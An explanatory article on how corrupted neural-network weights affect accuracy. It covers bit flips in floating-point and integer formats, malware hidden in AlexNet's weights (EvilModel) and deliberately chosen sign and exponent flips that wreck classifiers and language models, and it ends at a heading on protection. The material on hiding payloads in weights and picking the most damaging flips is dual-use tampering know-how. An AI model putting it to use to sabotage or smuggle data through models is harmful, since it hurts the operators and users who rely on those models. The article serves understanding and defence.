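# Corrupted parameters in neural networks: why a damaged model can keep its accuracy and go unnoticed

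## What parameters are and what it means to corrupt them

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. A small image classifier has tens of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions or even trillions. A process called training sets their values. An operator then copies them into the memory of the machines that run the model and leaves them unchanged. Parameter corruption is any change to the stored parameters that the operator did not intend. A failing memory chip or an attacker can cause it.

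Published experiments on how much corruption a network can tolerate seem to contradict one another. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) randomly flipped stored bits, turning 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s, in a network of 330,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. The intact network classified 99.59% of the test images correctly. Average accuracy was 99.52% with one bit in a thousand flipped (about 5,300 flips) and still 96.95% with one in a hundred flipped (about 53,000). In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for the most damaging single flip in each of 19 image classifiers, including digit recognisers. Most of the 19 had at least one parameter where flipping one particular bit destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy.

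Both results stand. Reconciling them takes some arithmetic about what a parameter does and how a computer writes it down.

### Layers and training

A network works in layers. Each layer receives a row of numbers, x, and produces another row, y, chiefly by one multiplication:

y = xW

Here W is a table of weights with a row for every input and a column for every output. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by the matching weight in that output's column and adds up the products. With inputs (2, 1) and a column of weights (0.5, 0.25), the output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25. Most layers then add another parameter, the bias, and apply a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the inputs to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer's inputs are the brightness of the pixels, and the last layer's outputs are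 one score per category. In a language model, the last layer outputs one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

The formula shows that if a weight is off by δ, its output is off by δ times the input that the weight multiplies, and the layer's other outputs do not change. If that input is zero, even a large error in the weight has no effect. Later layers combine the changed output with others, and the error may be negligible in a sum of thousands of terms or, if it is big enough, dominate the sum.

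Training sets the weights, starting from random values. It runs examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, which is called the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward from the last layer to the first to find which direction each weight should move to lower the loss, and each weight moves slightly in that direction. After many repetitions, training ends and the weights stay fixed. Nearly all of them end up between −1 and 1, as Qin and colleagues point out, and many are close to zero.

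### Accuracy and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test items that a model gets right. A classifier converts its final scores into probabilities and answers with the most probable category. If damage lowers the probability of the right category from 0.95 to 0.55, that category is still the most probable, so the accuracy does not change. Blind guessing scores about 10% on ten digits and 25% on questions with four options, so even a useless model usually scores above zero. The 90% loss in *Terminal Brain Damage* is relative to the original accuracy, such as a fall from 99% to 9.9%, which for digits is no better than guessing.

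How a language model is scored depends on the task. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a study of hardware errors in three language models, Huang, Di and Li (2026) counted correct choices on multiple-choice questions, compared final answers in mathematics, and ran generated programs against prepared tests.

Perplexity needs no questions, only a real text. Before each token of the text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Write pᵢ for the probability it gave to the token that did come, and N for the number of tokens. Then

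perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that assigns a probability of 1/20 to each token that actually comes next has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were guessing at random among 20 tokens. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Perplexity depends on the probability itself, not just on which token ranks first, so it rises when the model becomes less confident in the right token, even if accuracy doesn't change. But it is averaged over ordinary text, so a good value is not evidence that the model can still complete a proof.

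### How a computer stores a weight

The traditional format for a weight is the 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold an exponent e, and 23 bits hold a fraction f (also called the mantissa). Together they stand for

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × 1.f

Take a weight of 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625. Its stored exponent is 121, which in binary is 01111001, and its fraction bits are all 0. The effect of one flip depends entirely on where it lands:

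| Flipped bit | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0156250019 | about 2 billionths |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0234375 | 0.0078 |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 | 0.03125 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2⁻⁷⁰, practically zero | 0.0156 |
| Highest exponent bit | 2¹²², about 5 × 10³⁶ | about 5 × 10³⁶ |

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *RangeGuard*. A flip in the fraction changes a value by at most half its size, and a flip of the sign changes it by exactly twice its size. A flip in exponent bit p, counting from 0, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ, which for the top bit is 2¹²⁸. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there can only make the weight vastly larger. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks a weight towards zero, so the network loses only one small contribution.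 Hong and colleagues found that in five of their models, every flip that reduced accuracy by more than a tenth was from 0 to 1.

Integers behave better. Quantization, the practice of storing parameters with fewer bits, often turns each weight into an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127, together with a scale that a whole group of weights shares. With a scale of 0.003125, our weight of 0.015625 becomes 5, in binary 00000101. Flipping the sign bit turns 5 into −123, and the weight becomes −0.384. This is a serious error for that weight, but the value still lies within the range that the format allows to every other weight in the group. When Hong and colleagues converted a digit recogniser to 8-bit integers, the share of parameters in which some single flip could cost more than a tenth of the accuracy fell from 49% to zero. (The scale is a weak spot, since it is usually a floating-point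 number itself, and a flip in it rescales the whole group.)

Qin and colleagues stored each weight as a 16-bit whole number marking a position between the network's smallest and largest weights, so a single flip could move a weight by at most half of that range. They chose this format because they expected hardly any robustness from the usual floating-point numbers. In their example, flipping one exponent bit in a 16-bit floating-point number turns 0.33 into 21,840. The limit on the size of each change largely explains why their network tolerated tens of thousands of flips, while flips without that limit ruined the classifiers in *Terminal Brain Damage*.

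The same problem affects language models, not only older image classifiers. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that shortens the fraction but keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, including the dangerous top one. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, at one bit position at a time. Flips in sign or fraction bits had no significant effect on accuracy until the rate reached one in 100,000, and even a tenth of that rate means roughly 150,000 flips per run. At the top exponent bit, an average of 1.5 flips per run reduced 10 runs out of 100 to near guessing. The experiment exposed both stored weights and intermediate signals, and most flips hit the signals because they outnumbered the weights by about 156 to 1. The counts therefore don't carry over directly to corrupted parameters, but a flip changes a number in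 the same way in either place, so the number of flipped bits alone is a very poor guide to the size of the damage.

### Four questions for a claim of robustness

A statement that some network "tolerates errors" is therefore close to empty until its author supplies four details:

1. What share of the parameters changed?
2. By how much did they change?
3. Did chance or choice determine the changes?
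4. Which test produced the score?

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines parameter corruption by how many parameters change and how large the change is overall. It writes the damaged parameters as w + a, where w is the original list and a is the list of changes. At most n entries of a can differ from zero, and the overall size of a must equal some small number ε. The two limits are independent, since a corruption can be small in overall size but change every weight, or be large in overall size but change only a hundred weights.

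A bit error rate is the fraction of all stored bits that flip, and it can be mistaken for the fraction of weights damaged, which is higher because each weight has many bits. At a rate of one in a hundred, where the digit recogniser still scored 96.95%, about 15% of its weights contained at least one wrong bit. Real hardware has much lower rates. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts them at 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-centre memory with error correction, and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for the small, fast memory on a chip at normal voltage. But a model with eight billion 16-bit parameters has 128 billion bits, so the lowest of these rates yields, on average, about one flip in every eight copies of the model, and the highest yields more than a thousand in each copy.

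Suppose an output sums 4,096 inputs of equal strength, and every weight is wrong by the same small amount. If the signs of the errors are random, most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about 64 times that of a single weight (64 is the square root of 4,096). If someone picks the signs so that all the errors push the same way, the total is 4,096 times that of a single weight. Sun and colleagues prove something similar for whole networks, that the more parameters a small random change touches, the less likely it is to come close to the worst change of the same size. Hong (2020), in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, a plain-language summary of his group's work, remarks that much of the faith in robust networks came from best cases and averages. Pruning, the deliberate removal of parameters, is a best case because engineers pick the parameters whose loss will do least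 harm. Averages over random errors hide the rare runs in which the network's accuracy collapses.

The choice of test affects how much damage a network appears to tolerate. The digit recogniser kept 95% of its original accuracy up to a bit error rate of 0.012. A different network, which Qin and colleagues trained to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, kept 95% only up to about 0.00002, a rate some 600 times lower. In a language model, the form of the questions can hide a fault completely. Huang and colleagues injected one bit flip per run and scored the model on 13 tasks. Average losses were at most about four points on multiple-choice questions and five on tasks with longer answers. When the flip came after the first word of the reply, the multiple-choice scores barely changed, because the first word had already settled the answer.

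Whether a test detects the damage also depends on how the model fails. Wen and colleagues sorted the corrupted answers of language models on competition mathematics and programming problems. At high error rates, the output was obvious gibberish. At the lowest rates, most of the corrupted answers were grammatical and coherent in form but had contradictions or false steps in the reasoning. Such a model would pass a test of fluent prose, so a casual user is least likely to notice the lightest damage.

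### Stored weights, passing errors and the software around the model

A corrupted weight affects every request that uses it until the operator reloads the model. In a computation error, the processor multiplies two correct numbers and gets a wrong product, but the stored weights remain intact for the next calculation. Huang and colleagues simulated both kinds of error on a set of programming problems, where the intact models averaged 42.4%. A computation error while the model was processing the question lowered the average to 40.2%, and a flip in a stored weight at the same stage lowered it to 38.2%. They attribute the difference to the damaged weight continuing to disturb every later token. Temporary errors can still do lasting harm to an answer, because a language model uses the words it has already generated as input, and one wrong word can lead to more.

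Faults in the surrounding software don't affect the weights or the arithmetic. A program may send a request to the wrong version of a model, or choose badly among the tokens the model gave high probabilities. In either case, the user sees worse answers but cannot tell what caused them. An operator can identify the cause only with a check suited to it.

The word "undetected" therefore needs some caution. Silent data corruption is an engineering term for a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without raising an error signal. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports how often this happened when bits were flipped in the calculations of two language models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The system detected an error after between 18% and 30% of the flips. Flips in the top exponent bit caused silent corruption in about 24% of cases, and in Llama 3.2 they did so about 96 times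 as often as flips in low-order bits. "Silent" here means only that the machine raised no error signal. An accuracy test or an attentive user might still have noticed the corruption.

Whether damage goes undetected depends on which check is used. If the lowest fraction bit of one weight flips, the model will pass practically any accuracy test, but a bit-by-bit comparison with a reference copy (one known to be intact) will reveal the change. If a processor miscalculates, the model's answer may be nonsense even though its weights still match the reference copy.

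## AlexNet with part of its weights overwritten by foreign data

The most widely repeated claim about how much damage a network can take comes from computer security. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote part of an image classifier with malware and measured its accuracy afterwards, to show that a model file could carry malware unnoticed. The experiment also measures tolerance to damage, because the malware's bytes had nothing to do with classifying images.

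Wang and colleagues report that their 178 MB network held 36.9 MB of foreign data and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Press coverage favored another of their figures. Vice's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI’s ‘Neurons’ and It Worked Scarily Well* reported that malware could replace around half of the neurons while accuracy stayed above 93.1%. TechNadu's *Chinese Researchers Hid Malware Inside AI Without Affecting Its Functions* described the half as "50% of the AI's code". Both figures come from real measurements, but neither measurement covers half the network.

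### Which half

The network was AlexNet, a design that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. The last three are fully connected, and each multiplies its input by a weight matrix, y = xW. A neuron in these layers is one output with its column of weights and its bias. The first two fully connected layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the third has ten, one per category.

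Wang and colleagues trained this network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories, with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. The intact network classified 93.75% of the test pictures correctly. They then replaced neurons in the second fully connected layer, the last one before the output:

| Neurons replaced | Share of that layer | Accuracy |
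|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93.75% |
| 1,025 | 25% | 93.63% |
| 2,050 | 50% | 93.11% |
| 2,285 | 56% | about 92.75% |
| 2,900 | 71% | about 90% |
| 3,290 | 80% | about 80% |
| 4,096 | 100% | about 10% |

The well-known figure of half therefore refers to half the neurons in one layer. Vice wrongly credited the result to hidden layers that the researchers had left "completely intact", but the replaced neurons were in a hidden layer. Accuracy barely changes until about half of the layer's neurons have been replaced, then falls increasingly fast, reaching chance level when no original neurons remain.

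Each accuracy is an average over six malicious files. None of the files filled more than five neurons, so Wang and colleagues repeated each one until it filled the number of neurons they wanted. They therefore tested six repeating patterns rather than thousands of independent random values.

### Half the neurons and a fifth of the bytes

At four bytes per parameter, a 178 MB network has about 45 million parameters. The last hidden layer has 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, a little over a third. The 2,050 overwritten neurons make up about half of that layer and have 8.4 million weights, less than a fifth of the network. They held about 24 MB of foreign data, or 13% of the file. That percentage is lower than the share of weights because only part of each new weight was foreign data.

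The 36.9 MB figure comes from a procedure that included retraining. It is 21% of the file (36.9 / 178 = 0.207) and took up 3,150 neurons, more than three quarters of the layer. According to the table, this much damage should cut accuracy to between 80% and 90%. Wang and colleagues got it back to within a point of the original by holding the overwritten layer fixed and passing the training pictures through the network once more, so that the other layers could adjust. Without retraining, the most they could replace for the same loss of accuracy was 2,285 neurons, or 26.8 MB. This smaller figure, 15% of the file, is the better one for damage to a model already in use, because people don't retrain a model to compensate for a fault they haven't noticed.

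Retraining restored this network's accuracy to more than 50% even with 4,050 of the 4,096 neurons overwritten. It restored almost no accuracy in a second version that differed only in lacking batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's output using an average and a spread recorded during training. Foreign weights change a neuron's average and spread, so the recorded values no longer fit, and another pass through the training pictures would update them. This update probably explains much of the recovery, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

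### Why this layer tolerated so much

The first fully connected layer was far more fragile. Replacing 55 of its 4,096 neurons, about one in 75, lowered accuracy by one point, the same loss as replacing 2,285 neurons in the next layer. Accuracy fell below 90% after 160 neurons were replaced and below 80% after 340. Without batch normalization the gap was smaller, and a one-point loss took 600 neurons in the first layer and 2,020 in the next. (The text of *EvilModel* gives the first layer's figures without batch normalization alongside the next layer's figures with it. The longer follow-up, *EvilModel 2.0* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), corrects this.)

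Wang and colleagues also overwrote the convolutional layers, and accuracy fell more the later the overwritten layer came. The last hidden layer was the most tolerant of the seven layers they compared. One likely reason is that a bad neuron there disturbs only the ten final scores, while a bad neuron one layer earlier feeds a wrong number to all 4,096 neurons of the next layer.

The choice of layer makes the result a best case, but the choice of neurons does not. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes the method as a careful selection of weights that had "atrophied" during training, but Wang and colleagues replaced the neurons of a layer in order. The layer must therefore have had spare capacity throughout, not just in a few dead neurons.

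AlexNet was also much too large for the job. Its designers built it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Here it sorted pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, enlarged to fit its input, into ten. It had over 130 times as many parameters as the digit recogniser of Qin and colleagues, which also had ten categories to tell apart. (A later section takes up the theory of spare capacity.)

The new weights were also of ordinary size. In a neuron that Wang and colleagues examined, the original weights lay between −0.026 and 0.029, and they kept every replacement below about 0.031 in magnitude. The experiment therefore measured tolerance to millions of wrong values of ordinary size. It does not show that the same network would survive one enormous value, such as one produced by a flip in the top exponent bit.

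*EvilModel 2.0* compares two ways of writing the same 2.3 MB file into SqueezeNet, its smallest network at 4.74 MB. Either way, the file takes up nearly half of the model. Accuracy fell from 58.2% to 0.8% when the file replaced most of each weight it touched, but stayed at 58.2% when the file replaced only the low-order half of each weight, which changes a weight by less than 1% of its value.

### Other networks

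For the follow-up, Wang and colleagues took ten publicly available classifiers trained on ImageNet, the set of photographs in 1,000 categories, where blind guessing scores 0.1%. They wrote 19 files of different sizes into them without retraining. These are the results for the largest file, 19.94 MB, written in the same way as in the first experiment:

| Network | Size | Share of bytes replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
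|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 548 MB | 3.6% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| AlexNet | 233 MB | 8.6% | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| ResNet101 | 170 MB | 11.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% |
| Inception | 104 MB | 19.2% | 69.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet50 | 98 MB | 20.4% | 76.1% | 59.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 50 MB | 40.1% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet18 | 45 MB | 44.6% | 69.8% | 20.9% |

The 2021 headline result does not hold for ResNet50 or ResNet101. ResNet50 lost almost 17 points of accuracy, while the retrained AlexNet lost less than one point with nearly the same share of its bytes replaced. Even ResNet101, with 12% replaced, lost almost seven points.

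Wang and colleagues say the larger models are more fault-tolerant. The table supports this only weakly, because a file of fixed size is a smaller share of a larger model. Replacing 3.6% of VGG19 doesn't show whether it would keep its accuracy with 20% replaced.

GoogLeNet's accuracy stayed at exactly 62.462% for all 17 files up to 7.1 MB, then fell to 51.3% with the next larger file. If the network were tolerating damage to weights it uses, its accuracy would fluctuate slightly, as it does in the other networks. The smaller files probably overwrote parameters that GoogLeNet doesn't use to classify, since it has extra output branches that serve only in training, so this row may not show real tolerance.

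More recent experiments instead overwrite the low-order bits of every weight. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) looked for ways to save electricity. They set more and more low-order bits of every 32-bit weight to zero in nine ImageNet classifiers until accuracy fell by more than 1%. Eight of the networks tolerated 18 to 20 bits. AlexNet tolerated 24, which leaves only the sign and a rough order of magnitude, and its accuracy dropped sharply at the 25th. AlexNet, the source of the famous figure, needed the least precision of the nine, so it is not representative of networks in general.

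Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, found similar tolerance to overwriting in four transformers, the family of designs that includes today's language models. They overwrote the lowest 19 bits of every weight in the main layers, and average accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they used only 512 test items, so one item changes accuracy by 0.2 points, and the tasks were easy. One was telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and the other was sorting photographs into ten categories. The weights were also all 32-bit numbers. A model stored in bfloat16 lacks 16 of those 19 bits, so it has far fewer bits that can be overwritten harmlessly.

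### Why the scans and the accuracy test passed

Wang and colleagues uploaded some of their overwritten models to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. None of the 58 programs flagged the models, although at least half had detected each malicious file when it was uploaded on its own. Antivirus programs look largely for known patterns, and scattering the data among millions of weights broke up those patterns. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Vice that the programs missed the data "only because nobody is looking in there". He also doubted that the technique would help an attacker much, because anyone who can run a program to recover the data already controls the machine.

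The model passed the accuracy test because the test counts only right answers, not the probabilities the model assigns to them. In another experiment in *EvilModel 2.0*, the researchers replaced one of 128 neurons in a layer of a small face recogniser. Its accuracy did not change, but on one picture the probability it gave to the right answer rose from 0.889 to 0.938.

Neither check compares the weights with a reference copy, which in practice is done with file hashes. Wang and colleagues do recommend that users verify a model's integrity before running it.

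Without a reference copy, an inspector has to judge from the weights alone whether they are damaged. Wang and colleagues tried entropy, a measure of how irregular a file's bytes are. Embedding the largest file raised VGG19's entropy from 7.4449 to 7.4452. But the intact Inception network had an entropy of 7.3929, so the difference between two intact models can be well over a hundred times the change caused by the damage. Entropy therefore helps only an inspector who already knows the intact model's value.

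Foundjem and colleagues cite Model X-Ray, a 2026 detector that learns from a few examples to recognise data hidden in low-order bits. As a precaution, their own method overwrites those bits in every model without checking for hidden data. This takes about 54 milliseconds and destroys whatever the bits held. They state that the method's guarantee doesn't cover changes to higher-order bits, and the AlexNet experiment changed those as well.

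Other researchers search weights for statistical traces of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme on such tampering, cautions that these traces vary with the task and the architecture. A detector tuned on networks that use most of their weights for a hard task may not work on oversized networks like the clothing classifier, which use a smaller share of theirs, and vice versa.

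Another approach is to monitor what a model file does when a computer loads it, without inspecting the weights. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports 41 malicious models that a monitor of this kind found on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. One was presented as a language model that needs about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kB. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's own scanners had flagged it. The monitor caught it because the file launched a system command when loaded. A monitor like this would not have detected the foreign bytes in AlexNet if they had come from a failing disk, because wrong weights don't launch commands.

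## Random errors and worst-case errors in the same image classifiers

The bytes that overwrote AlexNet were not chosen to reduce its accuracy. To learn how much more harm deliberately chosen changes would do, researchers have to damage the same network in two ways, with random corruption and with worst-case corruption, which consists of changes of the same size chosen to do the most harm.

Sun and colleagues compared random and worst-case errors in ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier that correctly classifies 72.5% of its ImageNet test photographs. They changed every weight in some runs and only 100 in others. Within a run, each changed weight moved up or down by the same amount. They chose the weights and directions at random for random corruption, and for the worst case they chose those that raise the loss most steeply.

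| What changed | Accuracy after random changes | Accuracy after chosen changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight, by 0.0001 | no change | 62.2% |
| Every weight, by 0.001 | no change | 22.2% |
| Every weight, by 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| Every weight, by 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 weights, by 0.1 | no change | 67.5% |
| 100 weights, by 1 | no change | 0.1% |
| 100 weights, by 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When every weight moves by 0.001, random and worst-case errors differ only in which weights increase and which decrease. The network with random errors is as accurate as the original, while the one with worst-case errors misclassifies nearly four in five photographs. Moving just 100 weights by 1, about one weight in every 218,000, leaves accuracy unchanged if the errors are random but reduces the network to guessing among 1,000 categories if they are worst-case.

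However, random corruption quickly catches up as the changes get larger. It does roughly as much harm as chosen corruption a tenth of its size, and once every weight moves by 0.1, random changes are harmful enough that choosing them is unnecessary.

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues calculated the steepest directions on the same photographs they used for scoring, which may slightly exaggerate the harm of the chosen changes. But following the steepest slope finds a very bad change, not necessarily the worst one, so the true worst-case accuracy may be even lower. The gap between chosen and random changes also depends on the task. The same design, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories, kept its 94.3% accuracy even when 100 chosen weights moved by 1. When 100 weights moved by 10, accuracy fell to 44.8% after chosen changes and 77.1% after random ones.

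### Why chance does so little damage

Backpropagation gives a slope for every weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the list of slopes g and the list of changes to the weights δ. If the changes are small, each one contributes its slope times its size, and the contributions add up:

change in loss ≈ g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

We fix the overall size of the damage by setting its length ‖δ‖ to ε, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sum Σgᵢδᵢ then reaches its largest value, ε‖g‖, when δ points in the same direction as g, so that every weight moves the harmful way and those with the steepest slopes move most.

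In a random direction each entry of δ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum averages to zero. Its typical size follows from its square. The n squared entries of δ add up to ε², and chance favours none of them, so each averages ε²/n. The products of two different entries average to zero. The square of the sum therefore averages ε²‖g‖²/n, and its typical size is

ε‖g‖ / √n

The worst-case error changes the loss √n times as much as a typical random error of the same length, where n is the number of parameters. ResNet-34 has about 21.8 million parameters, so the ratio is about 4,700. If the worst error of a certain length raises the loss by 1, a random error of that length typically changes the loss by about 0.0002, and half the time it lowers it.

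Sun and colleagues checked the theory on an older type of language model, using 10,000 random changes of one fixed length. The chosen change of that length raised the loss by 0.044, while 90% of the random changes moved it by less than 0.00004, about a thousandth as much. The formula predicts 0.000015 for that 90% mark, so random changes did nearly three times the expected harm. This error is noticeable but small compared with the thousandfold difference between the chosen and random changes.

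### Where the approximation fails

In the ResNet-34 table, random corruption had to be only about ten times as large as chosen corruption to do similar harm, far below the factor of 4,700. Part of the difference comes from how the runs were set up. If every weight has to move by the same amount, the weights that affect the loss most cannot move more than those that barely affect it, so the chosen change is not the most harmful change of its length.

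The ten-category network allows a fairer comparison, because Sun and colleagues also tested it with chosen changes limited only by their total length. A chosen change of length 0.2 lowered its accuracy to 71.4%. Moving every weight by 0.01 in a random direction, a change of length about 46, lowered it to 75.1%. The random change had to be about 230 times as long as the chosen one to do similar damage. That ratio is only about a twentieth of what the formula predicts.

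Curvature probably explains most of what remains. The formula treats the loss as linear, but training stops near a minimum, where slopes are small and the loss curves upward in most directions. The next term of the approximation accounts for this curvature. For a random change of length ε, it averages ½ε²h, where h is the average curvature over all the weights. Positive and negative changes do not cancel in this term, and it grows with the square of the length, so a random change ten times as long does a hundred times the harm. This fits how abruptly random corruption starts to matter. Moving every weight in ResNet-34 by 0.001 did not reduce its accuracy, but moving every weight by 0.01 reduced it by 42 points.

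No such approximation works for exponent-bit flips. A flip in the top exponent bit can turn a weight of about 0.016 into 5 × 10³⁶, and the slope and curvature at 0.016 can't be used to estimate the loss that far away. The damage then depends little on how sensitive the chosen weight is, because the new value is so large.

### Single bit flips in 19 classifiers

Hong and colleagues called a parameter vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In 18 of their 19 classifiers, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and in the other one, 99% were.

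The researchers flipped every bit of every parameter in the eight digit recognisers. Doing the same for VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken an estimated 942 days, so for the five ImageNet classifiers they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters. They scored each damaged network on a tenth of the test photographs. Because flipping other bits can also do harm, the ImageNet shares are more likely too low than too high.

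The sign of the weight explains most of why about half the parameters are vulnerable. Nearly all these networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero between one layer and the next. If a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the layer passes on an enormous number that outweighs everything else. If it makes a negative weight enormously negative, ReLU turns the result into zero, and the network loses one neuron's output. One classifier was a copy of another, except that it replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative numbers through. In the copy, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable, compared with 50% in the original. In a digit recogniser that was examined layer by layer, negative weights were also vulnerable in the first layer and in the last, which has no ReLU after it.

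Extra capacity gave no protection. When Hong and colleagues doubled the width of a digit recogniser's layers, the share of vulnerable parameters stayed at 50%. In the same comparison on a ten-category photograph classifier, it stayed at 47%. AlexNet's spare neurons could compensate for others that no longer contributed, but more neurons do not help against a single value so large that it dominates the sum. Flipping a bit in a parameter that the network never uses does no harm. The InceptionV3 classifier had a fairly low vulnerable share, 40.8%, partly because, like GoogLeNet, it has output branches that are used only in training. Without those branches, the share rose to 46.5%.

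Random errors look more dangerous in these figures than in Sun and colleagues' experiment. In VGG16, 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable at the top exponent bit, one of 32 bits, so at least 1.3% of random flips would do serious damage. If flips act independently, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of 100 would do such damage. The two studies are consistent because Sun and colleagues held the size of each change fixed, while a random bit flip occasionally produces an enormous change.

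### Sign flips, and which weights are critical

Hong and colleagues, who had tested sign flips only in their smaller networks, considered them harmless because flipping the sign of a weight between −1 and 1 changes it by at most 2. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested sign flips in 48 ImageNet classifiers and concluded that they can be harmful. Sign flips are useful for comparing random errors with deliberately chosen ones because they never produce a very large value.

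In many of the 48 networks, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently lower accuracy, though Galil and colleagues also list 16 particularly vulnerable networks that lost at least half of their accuracy at that number. When the flips were chosen rather than random, ten were enough to make 43 of the 48 networks lose more than 60% of their accuracy.

According to the study's abstract, which contains its best-known figure, two sign flips reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-34, by 99.8%. The detailed results vary with how the flips are chosen. One method reduced accuracy by 99.4% with a single flip, while a cruder method reduced it by only 6.6% with two. Results for other networks varied just as widely. The cruder method reduced the accuracy of one version of ShuffleNetV2 by 94% with a single flip, but that of the base version of ConvNeXt by only 28% with ten.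 A small drop may only mean that the flips were poorly chosen, so these figures are lower bounds on the worst-case damage. Galil and colleagues found no clear link between a network's size and its vulnerability.

The critical weights were mostly large ones in the first few layers. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its own value. Near a minimum of the loss, the slope is almost zero, so the damage comes from the curvature and grows with the square of the weight. A weight's position can matter more than its size. ShuffleNetV2's largest weights are in its late layers, but it lost at most about 1% of its accuracy after five sign flips in the last layers.

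Flipping the sign of one weight in a first-layer filter can do a lot of damage. One common edge detector multiplies three neighbouring pixels in a row by 1, 2 and 1, the three below them by 0, and the three below those by −1, −2 and −1, then adds the products. Where the picture is uniform, the products cancel, so the filter responds only to edges. Flipping the sign of the 2 makes the weights add up to −4 instead of zero. The filter then responds to brightness even in uniform areas, and every later layer works from that altered output. Flipping the −2 as well brings the sum back to zero, which partly repairs the filter. Galil and colleagues observed in real networks that an extra flip can reduce the damage in this way. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy, but adding a third, in a filter that already had one, reduced the loss to 47%.

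Sun and colleagues also compared parts of a network, and their results only partly fit the pattern of fragile early layers. In ResNet-34, the last of four groups of layers was clearly the most robust, while the first three were about equally fragile under strong corruption. (They describe the lower layers as less robust in the text but as more robust in two captions, and the measured accuracies support the text.) In a translation model, the last layers were the most fragile. So early layers are critical in many image classifiers, but this does not hold for networks in general.

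The normalization layers were the most sensitive parts of both models, where one wrong scale affects a whole group of signals. Hong and colleagues found normalization layers resilient, but the two groups probably tested different values. Hong and colleagues flipped bits in the averages and spreads that these layers record during training, while Sun and colleagues followed the slope of the loss, which exists only for the learned scales and shifts.

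### Two sign flips in a language model

Galil and colleagues repeated the comparison on three language models, using a fixed set of 50 competition mathematics problems. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. Many of its weights belong to small sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Two chosen sign flips, in two different experts, reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 0%, even though damage to a single expert might be expected to affect few tokens.

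In a related test, flipping one exponent bit in an expert that handled only about 4% of the tokens turned the reply into gibberish from its first words, although the first several words had not passed through that expert. This suggests that the damage spread from the question, part of which the expert had processed. A language model uses its internal signals for earlier tokens to produce later ones, so one corrupted signal can affect the whole reply.

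Random sign flips in the same early part of the models had little effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27 flips. After 100, the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 86% to 80%, and Nemotron Nano, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, fell from 94% to 92%. Each problem is worth two points, so these losses amount to between one and four problems and could be partly luck. How the flips were chosen also mattered here. Thirty flips chosen one way in the early layers of Qwen3-4B reduced its accuracy by 2%, while four flips chosen another way from anywhere in the model reduced it by 95%.

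With the top exponent bit, choice again counted for less. A single chosen flip took all three models to 0%, and in one test a single random flip took Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. (Language models also have activation outliers, internal signals many times larger than their neighbours, and a later section explains how these make single weights so important.)

### Protecting a few weights

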